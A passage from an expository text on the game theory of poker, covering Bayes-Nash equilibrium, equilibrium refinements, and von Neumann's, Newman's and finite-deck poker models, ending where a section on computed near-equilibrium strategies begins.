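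If Bob calls with an even chance of winning, he and Ann each have half a prize on average. Their combined share falls from four thirds of a prize to one, and the other third goes to Carol, who is now certain of a prize without having played the hand. A pot contested by two players is therefore not zero-sum between them while anyone else is still in the tournament, and Ann can bluff more often because a call costs Bob more than the chips he risks. Once Carol is out, Ann and Bob are playing for a fixed total of prize money, so the two-player guarantee applies again.

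## Private cards as types: Bayes-Nash equilibrium

The equilibria so far came from comparing complete strategies, with results averaged over every deal. Bob's problem at the table looks narrower: Ann has bet, he holds a bluff-catcher, and he wants to know how likely she is to be bluffing. The economist John Harsanyi developed a theory for players who each have private information and must form beliefs about what the others know. In poker, his theory leads to the same equilibria as Nash's, but it also shows which of Bob's beliefs must be true for his guarantee to hold and which can be wrong without affecting it.

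### Replacing ignorance with a lottery

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished imperfect information from incomplete information. Poker players have imperfect information because they know the rules but not each other's hands. Players with incomplete information are unsure of the rules. They may not know, for example, what an opponent stands to gain from each outcome. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources, or exactly how much the other knows about its own.

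Game theorists already knew how to analyse imperfect information, but incomplete information seemed to lead to an endless regress. The price a firm should set depends on what its managers think a rival's costs are, what they think the rival's managers believe about the firm's costs, what they think the rival's managers believe about the firm's beliefs, and so on.

Harsanyi avoided the regress by rewriting the game.

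1. He put everything a player privately knows into a single description, the player's type. A firm's type covers its costs, its resources and what its managers have found out about the rival. (Harsanyi later used tiny private differences of this kind to explain randomising itself.)
2. He assumed a single probability distribution over all combinations of types, which every player knows. Economists now call it the common prior.
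3. He added a chance move at the start, which draws a combination of types from the common prior. Each player learns only their own type.

In the rewritten game everyone knows the rules, including the odds of the lottery, but nobody knows exactly how the lottery came out, so the game has imperfect rather than incomplete information. Harsanyi argued that a player should treat the two games as equivalent if they have the same strategies and payoffs, and if the players' own estimates match the odds calculated from the common prior. He reasoned that someone who maximises expected winnings uses a personal estimate of one third in the same way as a known chance of one third.

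| | Two firms competing on price | Kuhn's three-card poker |
|---|---|---|
| Type | a firm's costs, resources and information | the card held |
| Common prior | assumed odds for each combination of types | 1/6 for each of the six deals |
| Chance move | imaginary | the shuffle |

In poker the lottery is the actual deal of the cards, whereas for the firms it is a useful fiction. A player's type is their hand, and the prior comes from the shuffle, which makes every deal equally likely. If Bob holds the 2, he knows that Ann is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3. The types are not independent, since Ann can't hold Bob's card, but Harsanyi's method allows for that. Poker already had the form into which he converted other games, so von Neumann, Kuhn and Nash could analyse it before his work.

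The game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version in which every type is a separate player. Kuhn's game then has six players, an Ann and a Bob for each of the three cards. All six choose their plans, then a lottery picks one Ann and one Bob to play, and the others get nothing. Harsanyi regarded the two versions as essentially equivalent.

### The same equilibrium, one hand at a time

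In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as possible, given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. So whether Bob holds the 1, the 2 or the 3, his play must be best for that card. Nash's definition requires only that his strategy as a whole earn the most on average.

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* shows that strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the converted game exactly when they form a Bayesian equilibrium of the original. Peters's lecture notes, *Bayesian Equilibrium*, make the same point by comparing the equilibrium condition averaged over types with the condition for each type.

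This is because Bob's overall average is a weighted sum of his averages with each card, and he can choose how to play the 2 independently of how he plays the 3. If he could do better with the 2, he could change only that part of his plan and raise his overall average. A strategy is therefore best overall exactly when it is best with every card he can hold.

The result also implies that a Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many players, types and actions, such as full-size poker. The converted game is then finite, so Nash's theorem applies. Von Neumann's model, in which a hand is a number between 0 and 1, has infinitely many types, so Nash's theorem does not cover it and its equilibrium has to be calculated directly.

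### What a bet tells Bob

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. In the one-bet game, with a pot and bet of 100, Bob starts out knowing that Ann is equally likely to have a winner or a loser. In equilibrium she bets every winner and half her losers. When she bets, the chance that she is bluffing is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is the chance that Ann has a loser and bets it, and the denominator is the chance that she bets at all. This is the earlier indifference condition written as a belief, because calling and folding are worth the same to Bob when he thinks there is a 1/3 chance that she has a loser. If Ann checks, Bob knows that she has a loser.

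In Kuhn's game a check is evidence too, though weaker. Suppose Bob holds the 1 and Ann checks. She always checks the 2 and bets the 3 with probability z. Loriente and Diez calculate that Bob should believe she has the 2 with probability 1/(2 − z), which is 1/2 if she never bets the 3 and 1 if she always does.

Bob can bluff a third of the time both in the equilibrium where Ann always bets the 3 and in the one where she never bets it. In the first, he is certain that she has the 2, so a bluff can't run into the 3, but she calls with the 2 two thirds of the time. In the second, he risks running into the 3, but she calls with the 2 only one third of the time. In both cases, Bob loses one chip on average whether he bluffs or gives up.

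### Which beliefs have to be true

Two ingredients go into Bob's belief of 1/3: the odds of the deal and Ann's equilibrium strategy. The actual Ann may play quite differently.

| Ann's losing hands | Bluffs as a share of her bets | Bob collects if he calls half the time | Bob collects if he always folds | Bob collects if he always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never bluffs | 0 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| bluffs with half | 1/3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
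| bluffs with all | 1/2 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Bob's belief is correct only in the middle row, but if he calls half the time he collects 25 in all three. The belief alone would not protect him. If he is sure that a third of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling half the time and always folding are both best responses, but always folding lowers his floor from 25 to 0. His safety comes from the calling frequency, and the proof that an equilibrium strategy secures the value does not use his beliefs about Ann's play.

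The proof does use the odds of the deal, because the guarantee is an average over deals. Suppose Ann has a winner with probability w and always bets it. If Bob calls half the time, he wins 100 − 150w chips on average, whatever she does with her losers. His average is 50 chips when w is 1/3, 25 when it is 1/2, and zero when it is 2/3. When w is 4/5, he loses 20 chips a deal on average, whereas he would lose nothing by always folding.

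The shuffle fixes the odds at the start of a hand, but Ann's chance of having a winner on the last round also depends on how she played the earlier rounds. If Bob plays an equilibrium strategy for the whole game, his guarantee is an average over all deals and holds however Ann plays those rounds. She may do very well on the final bet if she reaches it with more winners than Bob expects, but she cannot reduce his average result below the value of the game. Bob loses this guarantee if he works out a new strategy for the last round from a guess about her cards. Ganzfried notes that solving the end of a hand separately can produce a strategy that is not an equilibrium of the full game.

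### When players disagree about the odds

Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, called a game consistent if a single common prior could have produced all the players' beliefs, and showed that this prior is then essentially unique. He recommended using a consistent model unless there was a special reason not to, but also extended the theory to inconsistent games. Poker has an obvious common prior because anyone can count the cards in a pack, but a player may misjudge the odds, or a dishonest dealer may change them.

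Harsanyi also used his theory to analyse how a player can exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. For example, suppose that in the one-bet game Ann has a winning hand half the time, Bob thinks she has one four times in five, and Ann knows he thinks so. In the game Bob believes he is playing, he should always fold to a bet. Ann can therefore bet every hand and collect the whole pot of 100, instead of her usual 75.

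An error in the other direction would do Bob no harm, because his calling rate is the same for any estimate below two thirds.

Ann is more vulnerable. In the earlier example, she has a winning hand a third of the time but thinks it is half the time, so she bluffs too often. Bob can then call every bet, which cuts her average share from 50 to about 33.

*Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change* (Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel, 2009) proves two bounds on this kind of damage in two-player zero-sum games. Let M be the most either player can win or lose in a deal, and d the largest difference between the true and assumed probabilities of any event. The value of the game under the assumed odds differs from the true value by at most 2Md. A strategy that is optimal for the assumed odds still guarantees, under the true odds, an expected result at most 4Md worse than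 the true value.

In Ann's case M is 150 chips, counting her ante of 50, and d is 1/6. This limits her shortfall to 100 chips, far more than the 17 she can actually lose. The formula is of little use for large errors like this one but more useful for small ones. If an imperfect shuffle changes no probability by more than one in a thousand, a strategy computed for a perfect shuffle falls short of its guarantee by at most 0.6 of a chip.

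The zero-sum condition matters here because in other games, as Einy and colleagues point out, a tiny change in the prior can change the equilibrium payoffs a lot, unless the players' beliefs after seeing their private information also stay close to what they were.

### Safe on average, not with every hand

Bob's guarantee applies to his average result over all his hands, not to each hand separately. In Kuhn's game, suppose Ann has the 1 and Bob plays his equilibrium strategy. If she checks and then folds to any bet, Bob wins one chip whether he has the 2 or the 3. If she bluffs, he breaks even on average with the 2, but with the 3 he always calls and wins two chips. The two hands are equally likely, so he averages one chip whether or not she bluffs.

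The swings are larger against the flawed opponents from the earlier section. The nit bets and calls only with the 3, while the maniac bets every 1 and 3 and calls with every 2. The figures below are Bob's average winnings with each card when he plays his equilibrium strategy in the second seat.

| Bob holds | Ann plays an equilibrium with no opening bets | Ann is a nit | Ann is a maniac |
|---|---|---|---|
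| 1 | −1 | −2/3 | −7/6 |
| 2 | 0 | −1/6 | −2/3 |
| 3 | +7/6 | +1 | +2 |
| all three | +1/18 | +1/18 | +1/18 |

After losing with a run of 2s against the maniac, Bob may feel that his strategy is failing. Calling with the 2 two thirds of the time would raise his worst possible average with that card from −2/3 to −1/3. But Ann could then erase his advantage of 1/18 over the whole game by never bluffing and betting every 3.

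In Selten's version, Bob is three separate players, and none of them can count on their usual result. Ann's bluffs move chips from the Bob with the 2 to the Bob with the 3, much as one player's bluffs in three-player poker move chips between the other two. But one real person plays all three Bobs in turn, so he loses nothing in the long run from transfers between them.

A strategy that is close to equilibrium on average can also make large errors with particular hands. Einy and colleagues show that if a strategy's average payoff is within a small amount of the best response's, its shortfall with a given type can be as large as that amount divided by the type's probability. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card private hands, so a strategy that falls short by a thousandth of a big blind per deal could fall about 1.3 big blinds short each time the player holds one particular hand.

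### Bets that should never happen

Bayes' rule is undefined when Ann makes a bet that she never makes in equilibrium, because the formula divides zero by zero. A Nash equilibrium can also include a foolish response by Bob to such a bet, because his response to a bet that never happens doesn't affect his average winnings.

Ponssard (1974), in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, gives a small example. In poker terms, Bob can see that he has the better hand, and Ann can either end play with no chips changing hands or bet one chip. If she bets and Bob calls, he wins her chip, and if he folds, she wins one of his. Bob should call, but he could fold up to half the time and still be in equilibrium, because Ann would gain nothing by betting. Both strategies guarantee him at least zero. If Ann bets by mistake, though, he wins a chip by always calling and nothing on average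 by folding half the time.

Several stricter definitions rule out such responses. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives each player a belief at every information set and requires the best action there, given that belief. Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule where it applies and can otherwise be anything. The sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) also restricts these other beliefs, which must be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small chance of happening by accident and that chance shrinks to zero. Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium requires each player's strategy to remain a best response under some pattern of such rare accidents by the other players.

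### Did Kuhn leave something out?

Loriente and Diez argue that Kuhn's 1950 solution is methodologically flawed because it leaves out beliefs. They make the same criticism of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Borel, and several recent papers on Kuhn's game, including Szafron and colleagues' work on three players. In their view, a player in a sequential game with private information must choose the best action at every information set, given consistent beliefs.

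Their own calculations, which use explicit beliefs, show that every one of Kuhn's equilibria is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with the same value of 1/18 of a chip to the second player. They attribute this to luck, and they are right that the two definitions of equilibrium can differ in other games.

The agreement in Kuhn's game arises because an equilibrium strategy is already a best response, at every information set that play can reach, to the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives. Leaving those beliefs unstated therefore changes nothing. Problems can arise only with bets that never happen, such as Ann's opening bet in the equilibrium where she checks every card. Bob must still call that bet with the 2 exactly a third of the time, since Ann could profit from betting if he called more or less often. Calling at this rate is a best response if he believes that the bet is a bluff one time in four.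 He would believe this if Ann bet by accident three times as often with the 3 as with the 1, so the equilibrium also passes the stricter test of Kreps and Wilson.

The charge also wrongly suggests that Kuhn needed Harsanyi's conversion. His players know all the rules and the odds of the deal, so the game has complete information from the start. Harsanyi remarked in 1967 that other writers had already discussed imperfect information extensively. The omission does not affect the guarantee, which holds whatever Bob believes about Ann's play.

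### Choosing between safe replies

A game can have infinitely many equilibria when several bet sizes are possible. Ganzfried studies the one-bet game with a second bet size. In the units used here, the pot is 100 and Ann can bet either 100 or 200. In equilibrium she only ever bets 200, and both players play as if that were the only size, so Bob calls a bet of 200 a third of the time. But he can call a bet of 100 with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and each probability gives a different equilibrium.

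If Bob called a bet of 100 less than half the time, Ann could profit by bluffing with that amount. If he called it more than two thirds of the time, her winning hands would earn more from a bet of 100 than from a bet of 200, which earns them about 167 on average. At any frequency in between, Bob is guaranteed at least 16.7 chips a deal on average, and his choice affects only how much Ann loses by mistakenly betting 100.

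| Bob's chance of calling 100 | Reason for choosing it | Cost to Ann of betting 100 with a winner | Cost to Ann of betting 100 with a loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Ann may think 100 is the best size | 16.7 | 0 |
| 5/9 | observable perfect equilibrium | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 2/3 | trembling-hand perfect equilibrium | 0 | 33.3 |

In the trembling-hand version, Ann makes every possible bet with at least some tiny probability, whichever hand she has. If she bet 100 equally rarely with winners and losers, half of those bets would be bluffs and Bob would always call. To keep him indifferent, she has to bet 100 twice as often with winners as with losers. She will make those extra bets only if they cost her nothing, and they cost her nothing when Bob calls two thirds of the time.

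Ganzfried objects that this assumes mistakes nobody has seen. Bob knows only that Ann has bet 100 with some hand. Under observable perfect equilibrium, he assumes that she is otherwise as rational as possible, and so makes the mistake with whichever hand costs her less. If the mistake cost less with one hand, all her bets of 100 would come from that hand, and Bob would want to always call or always fold. The costs must therefore be equal. If Bob calls with probability c, the mistake costs Ann 2/3 − c of the pot with a winner and 2c − 1 of the pot with a loser, so c = 5/9. (The paper's closing calculation prints 5/6, but its proof gives 5/9.) Calling 5/9 of the time also maximizes what Bob wins from the mistake in the worse of the two cases.

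Ponssard found the same 5/9 in 1974, before the idea had its name, in a version of the game where Ann has a winner only a third of the time. He used the same assumption, that the unexpected bet has some small overall chance of happening, and credited the suggestion to Harsanyi. He compared this approach with a rule proposed by Melvin Dresher, which weights each mistake by how often Ann holds the hand and gives 8/15 in Ponssard's game.

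Each of these rules is a guess about how people go wrong, so none can be right about every opponent. Ganzfried himself finds it natural to assume that a person who bets 100 thinks it is the best size, which supports 1/2, and he would use any real information about the opponent instead of these rules. Leaving the range is riskier. Ponssard contrasts a "tricky" opponent with a "stupid" one. If Bob decides that bets of 100 are mostly blunders with losing hands, he should call every one, and he will win more if he is right. But if Ann has anticipated this, she can bet 100 with every winner and check every loser, and his average falls from 16.7 to zero.

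Some mistakes can be punished only by a player who prepares for them in advance. In another of Ponssard's games, Ann sees a white card and a black card in random order and announces the colour of each, truthfully or not. After each announcement, Bob says whether he believes it. Ann wins 1 if he doubts a true announcement or believes a lie, loses 1 if he catches a lie, and gets nothing if he believes the truth. The game is worth 2/3 to her over the two cards. Announcing the same colour twice is a mistake, since one of the announcements must be a lie.

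Bob can hold Ann to an average of 2/3 by believing each announcement two times in three, but she then still averages 2/3 when she repeats a colour. He can do better by believing her first announcement one time in three. He then always believes the second if the colours differ, and believes it one time in three if they are the same. Ann still averages 2/3 if she names two different colours, but only 1/3 if she repeats one. To get this improvement, Bob has to change his reply to the first announcement, before Ann has made any mistake.

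## Bluffing without randomising

Most of the guarantees so far have required a player to randomise privately. In the one-bet game, Ann bluffs with half her losing hands, and because those hands are all alike, she has to choose at random which ones to bet. In von Neumann's model of poker, from his 1944 book with Morgenstern, Ann instead follows a fixed rule that prescribes one action for every hand. Even if she announces the rule, Bob can't push her average below the value of the game.

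### Von Neumann's game

Ann and Bob each ante one chip and receive a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The higher number wins. Ann can check, in which case they compare numbers for the two chips in the pot, or she can bet two chips. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

Ann's best plan is to bet with every number below some point a, check between a and a higher point b, and bet above b. Bob calls with every number above a point c between a and b. Ferguson and Ferguson find the three points by applying the indifference principle to the borderline hands, measuring payoffs as shares of the pot.

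- Bob's weakest calling hand, c, beats every bluff and loses to every value bet. Calling wins four chips when Ann's number is below a and loses two when it is above b, so 4a = 2(1 − b).
- Ann's strongest bluff is a. Checking it collects the two chips whenever Bob's number is lower, which is worth 2a. Betting it wins two chips when he folds and loses two when he calls. So 2c − 2(1 − c) = 2a, or a = 2c − 1.
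- Ann's weakest value bet is b. She would have beaten the hands that Bob folds anyway, so betting matters only when he calls. She gains two chips from callers between c and b and loses two to callers above b. These cancel when b is halfway between c and 1, so b = (1 + c)/2.

Putting the second and third equations into the first gives 8c − 4 = 1 − c, so c = 5/9. Then a = 1/9 and b = 7/9. Ann bets with numbers below 1/9 or above 7/9, and Bob calls with numbers above 5/9.

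Ann wins 1/9 of a chip per deal on average. All of this profit comes from betting, since the game would be even if she always checked. Her value bets contribute 8/81 and her bluffs 1/81, whereas bluffs make no profit in the one-bet game. A hand of 1/9 already collects 2/9 of a chip on average when she checks it, so Bob can let bluffs earn that much without tempting her to bluff more. He therefore calls with 4/9 of his hands instead of half.

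When Ann bets, Bob knows her rule but not her number. She bets on a band of width 1/9 at the bottom and one of width 2/9 at the top, so one bet in three is a bluff, the same share as before. With a number between 1/9 and 7/9, Bob earns nothing on average whether he calls or folds, and he already plays his other numbers optimally, so knowing the rule gains him nothing. Ann's number, which she has to keep hidden anyway, replaces the coin as the private random device that the guarantee requires.

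### Packs with only a few cards

Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger (2024), in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, kept von Neumann's rules and the bet of two chips but dealt from a pack of cards numbered 1 to n. A pure strategy is then any set of cards to bet or call with, so each player has 2ⁿ of them. The researchers compared every pair of pure strategies for packs of up to ten cards.

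| Cards | Ann bets with | Bob calls with | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the 4, and the 1 half the time | the 4, and the 2 half the time | 1/12 |
| 5 | the 5, and the 1 half the time | the 5, and either the 3 or the 4 | 1/10 |
| 6 | the 6, and the 1 half the time | the 5 and 6, and the 4 half the time, for example | 1/10 |
| 7 | 1, 6, 7 | 6, 7 and any one of 3, 4, 5 | 2/21 |
| 8 | 1, 7, 8 | 7, 8 and any one of 4, 5, 6 | 3/28 |
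| 9 | 1, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9, among other choices | 1/9 |

With four, five or six cards, only the highest card is worth a value bet. A pot-sized bet needs one bluff for every two value bets, so Ann should bluff with the 1 half the time, and she has to toss a coin to decide when. Bob has to call with half of the cards that beat the 1, so that she gains nothing by always bluffing with it. With five cards, he can call with two of the four. With four or six cards, an odd number of cards beat the 1, so he also has to toss a coin to decide whether to call with one of them.

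With six cards, Ann could avoid the coin by betting the 1, 5 and 6, which gives the right proportion of bluffs, but Bob's calls would then give her a reason to change. If he calls with one of his middle cards as well as the 5 and 6, she does better to check the 1 than to bluff with it. If he calls with no middle cards, she does better to check the 5. With seven cards, one extra calling card removes both reasons to change, so Ann no longer needs the coin.

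For larger packs, up to 27 cards, Krityakierne and colleagues searched only for rules with cut-off points. When the number of cards is a multiple of nine, the cut-offs fall exactly on von Neumann's fractions and the value is exactly 1/9. For 22 to 26 cards, Ann's average is between 0.110 and 0.111. Players need to randomise when they have too few distinct hands to make up the right proportions.

### Which hands should bluff

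Bluffing with a middling hand is a mistake in von Neumann's game, because checking such a hand is worth much more than checking one of the worst. If Ann bets with numbers from 4/9 to 5/9 instead of those below 1/9, her average winnings fall from 9/81 to 1/81.

In Borel's game, where a player who does not bet gives up the pot, the choice of bluffing hands does not affect the value of the game. With the same ante and bet, Bob calls with numbers above 1/2, and Ann bets every number above 1/2 and half of those below it. She can bluff with every number below 1/4, with every number between 1/4 and 1/2, or by tossing a coin each time her number is below 1/2.

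Ann's choice of bluffing hands does matter if Bob makes mistakes. Suppose he calls with every number above 0.4. If Ann bluffs with the lowest quarter of her numbers, his extra calls break even. If she bluffs with numbers from 1/4 to 1/2, some of her bluffs beat hands he calls with, and she gains 0.03 of a chip per deal.

Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy admissible if no other strategy does better against one plan of the opponent without doing worse against another. In Borel's game, Ann's only admissible optimal strategy is to bet whenever her number is above 1/4.

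In von Neumann's game Ann has only one optimal strategy, but Bob can choose among many. He must call with a third of the numbers between 1/9 and 7/9 overall, and with no more than a third of those from 1/9 up to any point in that range. If he instead called with everything from 1/9 to 3/9 and folded from there to 7/9, Ann could bet a hand of 1/2 and collect 14/9 chips on average, rather than the one chip she gets by checking. Bob's only admissible optimal strategy is to call with everything above 5/9. The table compares this strategy with one that uses dice, in which he calls a third of the time with each number from 1/9 to 7/9 and always with higher ones.

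| Ann bluffs with | Ann's average if Bob uses the cut-off | Ann's average if Bob uses dice |
|---|---|---|
| numbers below 1/9 | 9/81 | 9/81 |
| numbers from 4/9 to 5/9 | 1/81 | 8/81 |

Both strategies give Bob the same guarantee, but when he uses the dice, Ann loses almost nothing by her mistake. Spears proves the general point with an exchange argument. If Bob calls with one number and folds a higher one, he can fold the lower number and call with the higher one instead. This changes the result only when Ann's number lies between the two, and then it helps him.

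Fixed rules also work in games with more betting. *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, by Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, analyses a game in which Bob can bet two chips after Ann checks. Ann bets with numbers below 1/12 or above 5/6, and Bob bets after a check with numbers below 1/6 or above 2/3. Both players bluff with their worst hands without randomising, and Bob wins 1/12 of a chip per deal on average.

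Admissibility does not always leave only one optimal strategy. Ann has another admissible one in that game, in which she value bets with numbers from 2/3 to 5/6 and checks higher numbers as a trap. Ferguson and colleagues prefer the strategy without the trap, because Ann profits from it if Bob bets slightly too rarely after she checks. The strategy with the trap does better only if he calls much too rarely.

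They also solve a game in which Bob cannot bet after a check but can answer a bet with a pot-sized raise. He bluffs by raising with numbers from 23/42 to 24/42, just below those he calls with. As in Borel's game, he would otherwise fold these hands, so he gives up nothing by bluffing with them instead of worse ones.

### Letting Ann choose the size of her bet

If the players fix one bet size before the deal, Ann does best with a pot-sized bet. She averages 1/9 with it, and 1/10 with a bet of half or twice the pot. She can average more by choosing the size after seeing her hand, but von Neumann's solution then no longer holds.

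Norman (2012), in *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy*, proves that von Neumann's equilibrium disappears once Ann has a second, smaller bet size. Suppose she can also bet one chip. If Bob calls that bet with fewer than 59% of his hands, her bluffs earn more at the smaller size. If he calls more often, she can bet one chip with her 7/9 and get called mostly by worse hands, since only 22% of hands beat it. Either way she would abandon the original plan. Norman concludes that bluffing by a fixed rule, which conflicts with the intuition that bluffs have a random element, is a special feature of games with one bet size.

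Newman (1959), in *A Model for “Real” Poker*, had already solved the game with no limit on the bet. Ann checks with numbers from 1/7 to 4/7. Above 4/7 she bets more as her number rises, without limit, and below 1/7 she bluffs with the same bet sizes. The game is worth 1/7 of an ante to her. Her number again determines her bet, and she makes each bet with one strong hand and one weak hand.

| Bet | Ann's strong hand | Ann's weak hand | Bob calls above | Bluffs needed among such bets |
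|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the pot | 0.810 | 0.106 | 0.429 | 1/4 |
| the pot | 0.893 | 0.071 | 0.571 | 1/3 |
| twice the pot | 0.952 | 0.037 | 0.714 | 2/5 |
| five times the pot | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.857 | 5/11 |

*Sequential Rationality in Continuous No-Limit Poker* (Norman, 2014) argues that this solution fails because Bob's play is not always the best response to the bet he faces. When Ann bets the pot, Bob knows that she holds either 25/28 or 1/14. Norman takes these to be equally likely, so half of the bets would be bluffs, and Bob should call with every hand that beats a bluff instead of folding everything below 4/7. In Norman's corrected version, the weak hands bluff at random. The hand 1/14 bets the pot half the time and various other sizes the rest of the time, which brings the share of bluffs among pot-sized bets back to one third.

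However, the two numbers are not equally likely. Any exact number has a probability of zero, so the comparison has to use small bands around them. Bets between 1.9 and 2.1 chips come from strong hands between about 0.887 and 0.898 and from weak hands between about 0.069 and 0.074. The weak band is half as wide because, under Newman's rule, bet size changes faster with hand strength among the weak hands. One in three of these bets is therefore a bluff, which is the proportion needed to make Bob indifferent. Spears derives the general rule, which compares how quickly the strong and weak hands change as the bet grows. The paper prints the ratio of probabilities upside down at one point, but its indifference equation is correct. Newman's solution satisfies that equation at every bet size, so Norman's objection fails.

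The proposed correction is also flawed, because no ordinary probability distribution can spread its weight evenly over an infinite list of bets. But Norman is right that Ann may randomise. She collects 2/7 of a chip on average from every bluff, whatever its size and whichever weak number she holds. She could therefore draw her bets for all hands below 1/7 from the same distribution, provided that it produces each size as often as Newman's rule does. The value of the game is 1/7 whether or not she randomises.

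Ferguson and colleagues point out that Newman's rule reveals a lot about Ann's hand, because each bet narrows it to two numbers. This is harmless while Bob can only call or fold, but the strategy would be poor if he could raise. For example, if Bob held 0.95, he would be certain after a pot-sized bet that he had the better hand.

Real players can't bet without limit. Spears solves the game for any smallest bet L and largest bet U, both measured in pots, and again finds an equilibrium without randomising. With an ante of one chip, Ann's average is

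(1 − r³ − t³)/(7 − r³ − t³), where r = L/(1 + L) and t = 1/(1 + U).

| Bets allowed | Ann's average |
|---|---|
| the pot only | 0.111 |
| anything up to the pot | 0.127 |
| half the pot to twice the pot | 0.134 |
| anything up to twice the pot | 0.138 |
| any size | 0.143 |

The formula links von Neumann's 1/9 to Newman's 1/7. When Ann can bet anything up to the pot, she checks with numbers from 7/55 to 31/55, bets the full pot with numbers below 3/55 or above 49/55, and bets smaller amounts with the rest.

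Removing the bet limit lowers Ann's average winnings with some hands. A hand of 0.8 wins 0.78 of a chip on average when the limit is the pot and 0.77 when there is no limit. Bob has to be more careful when Ann can make very large bets, so he calls her moderate bets less often too. Her strongest hands gain more than these hands lose, with 0.99 going from 1.81 chips to 2.21.

### Why keep to the exact probabilities?

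In von Neumann's game, Ann bluffs by a fixed rule instead of at random, but with two thirds of his possible hands Bob still earns the same whether he calls or folds. In the one-bet game, he averages 25 chips a deal against her equilibrium strategy whether he calls always, never or half the time. If these choices all earn the same, why should he play his own equilibrium strategy?

Von Neumann's answer is that Bob doesn't know what Ann will do, and calling half the time gives him the highest guaranteed expected payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game this is a complete reason, because the guarantee holds however Ann plays, but it applies only if Bob cares about his worst case. If he is certain that Ann will always play her equilibrium strategy, he loses nothing by calling more or less often.

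The amount Bob can lose by departing from the optimal strategy also varies between games. In the one-bet game, he can lose a hundredth of an ante for each percentage point of error. In von Neumann's game, the loss grows with the square of the error. If Bob calls with numbers above 0.5 or above 0.6, instead of above 5/9, Ann's best reply wins 0.125 or 0.120 of a chip, respectively, instead of 0.111. A one-point error loses him less than a twentieth as much as in the one-bet game, because Ann gains by changing her play only with borderline hands, and she gains little with those.

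A player's wish to maximise their guaranteed payoff cannot explain every mixed equilibrium. When the sponsor pays Ann for successful bluffs, Bob would maximise his guaranteed payoff by calling half the time, but in equilibrium he calls two thirds of the time.

Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem offers a different answer. No description of a game captures everything the players care about. If each player has small private likes and dislikes that vary from deal to deal, each will almost always have a definite preference among the available actions, but their play will look random to an opponent who can't see those preferences.

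In the one-bet game, with a pot and a bet of 100 chips each, suppose that Bob is curious about Ann's cards. On each deal, seeing them is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 chips to him, and only he knows the amount. Ann gets a thrill from bluffing, which is also equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 chips and is known only to her. If Bob calls with probability c, a bluff earns Ann 100 − 200c plus her thrill, so she bluffs when the thrill exceeds 200c − 100. If a share q of her bets are bluffs, calling earns Bob 300q − 100 plus his curiosity, so he calls when his curiosity exceeds 100 − 300q. Solving the two conditions together gives a cut-off of about 5.3 chips for Ann and 4.7 for Bob.

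| Largest private feeling | Ann bluffs with a losing hand | Bob calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | 46.5% | 52.7% |
| 1 chip | 49.6% | 50.3% |
| shrinking to nothing | 50% | 50% |

No player randomises, and almost no player is ever indifferent between actions, but the frequencies of their actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved this for almost all finite games in which players choose once, at the same time, and have independent private preferences.

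This explains how people who never randomise on purpose could still produce equilibrium frequencies, but it does not give Bob a reason to feel safe. His cut-off is right only because he has allowed for how often Ann bluffs, and she for how often he calls, which requires each to know the range of the other's feelings. If Bob just followed his moods, Ann could exploit any tendency to call too often or too rarely. The feelings must also stay hidden. If Ann can tell from Bob's face when he is curious, she can predict whether he will call before she decides whether to bluff.

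The theorem also fits poker less neatly than it fits the one-bet game. It covers "regular" equilibria, a technical condition that fails when an equilibrium belongs to a continuous range of others, as all those of Kuhn's game do when the bet equals the ante. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe's *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (2024) studies games with several moves, adding small private disturbances to the payoffs at every possible ending. In games of perfect information where nobody moves twice, only the equilibrium found by reasoning backwards from the end survives. If a player can move more than once, other equilibria may survive, but they lead to the same course of play. These results concern games of perfect information, so they do not settle what happens in poker with several rounds of betting.

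*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Reny and Robson, 2004) combines the two answers. In its model, a player's private information is how likely they think it is that their opponent will find out their mixed strategy. Suppose Bob thinks Ann is playing her equilibrium strategy but has one chance in a thousand of discovering his calling rate and responding to it. He collects 25 at any calling rate if she doesn't discover it, but only by calling half the time if she does, so even this small risk makes calling half the time his best choice.

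Reny and Robson prove that, for almost all two-player games, such doubts can account for any regular equilibrium, with nearly every type of player strictly preferring its own strategy. They interpret a mixed strategy as partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about how the player will randomise. Players still randomise deliberately when the best replies form a cycle, as they do in the one-bet game.

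## Near-equilibrium strategies for full-size poker

Each extra card, bet size or betting round multiplies the number of decisions, so full-size poker is far too large to solve by hand. Computers can find strategies close to an equilibrium, which give a slightly weaker guarantee than an exact equilibrium would. A player who uses such a strategy and takes each seat equally often can lose, on average, no more per hand than the strategy's exploitability.

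Researchers usually measure winnings and losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb, giving up a big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues report in *DeepStack* (2017) that professionals consider 50 mbb a sizeable winning margin.

### Learning from regret

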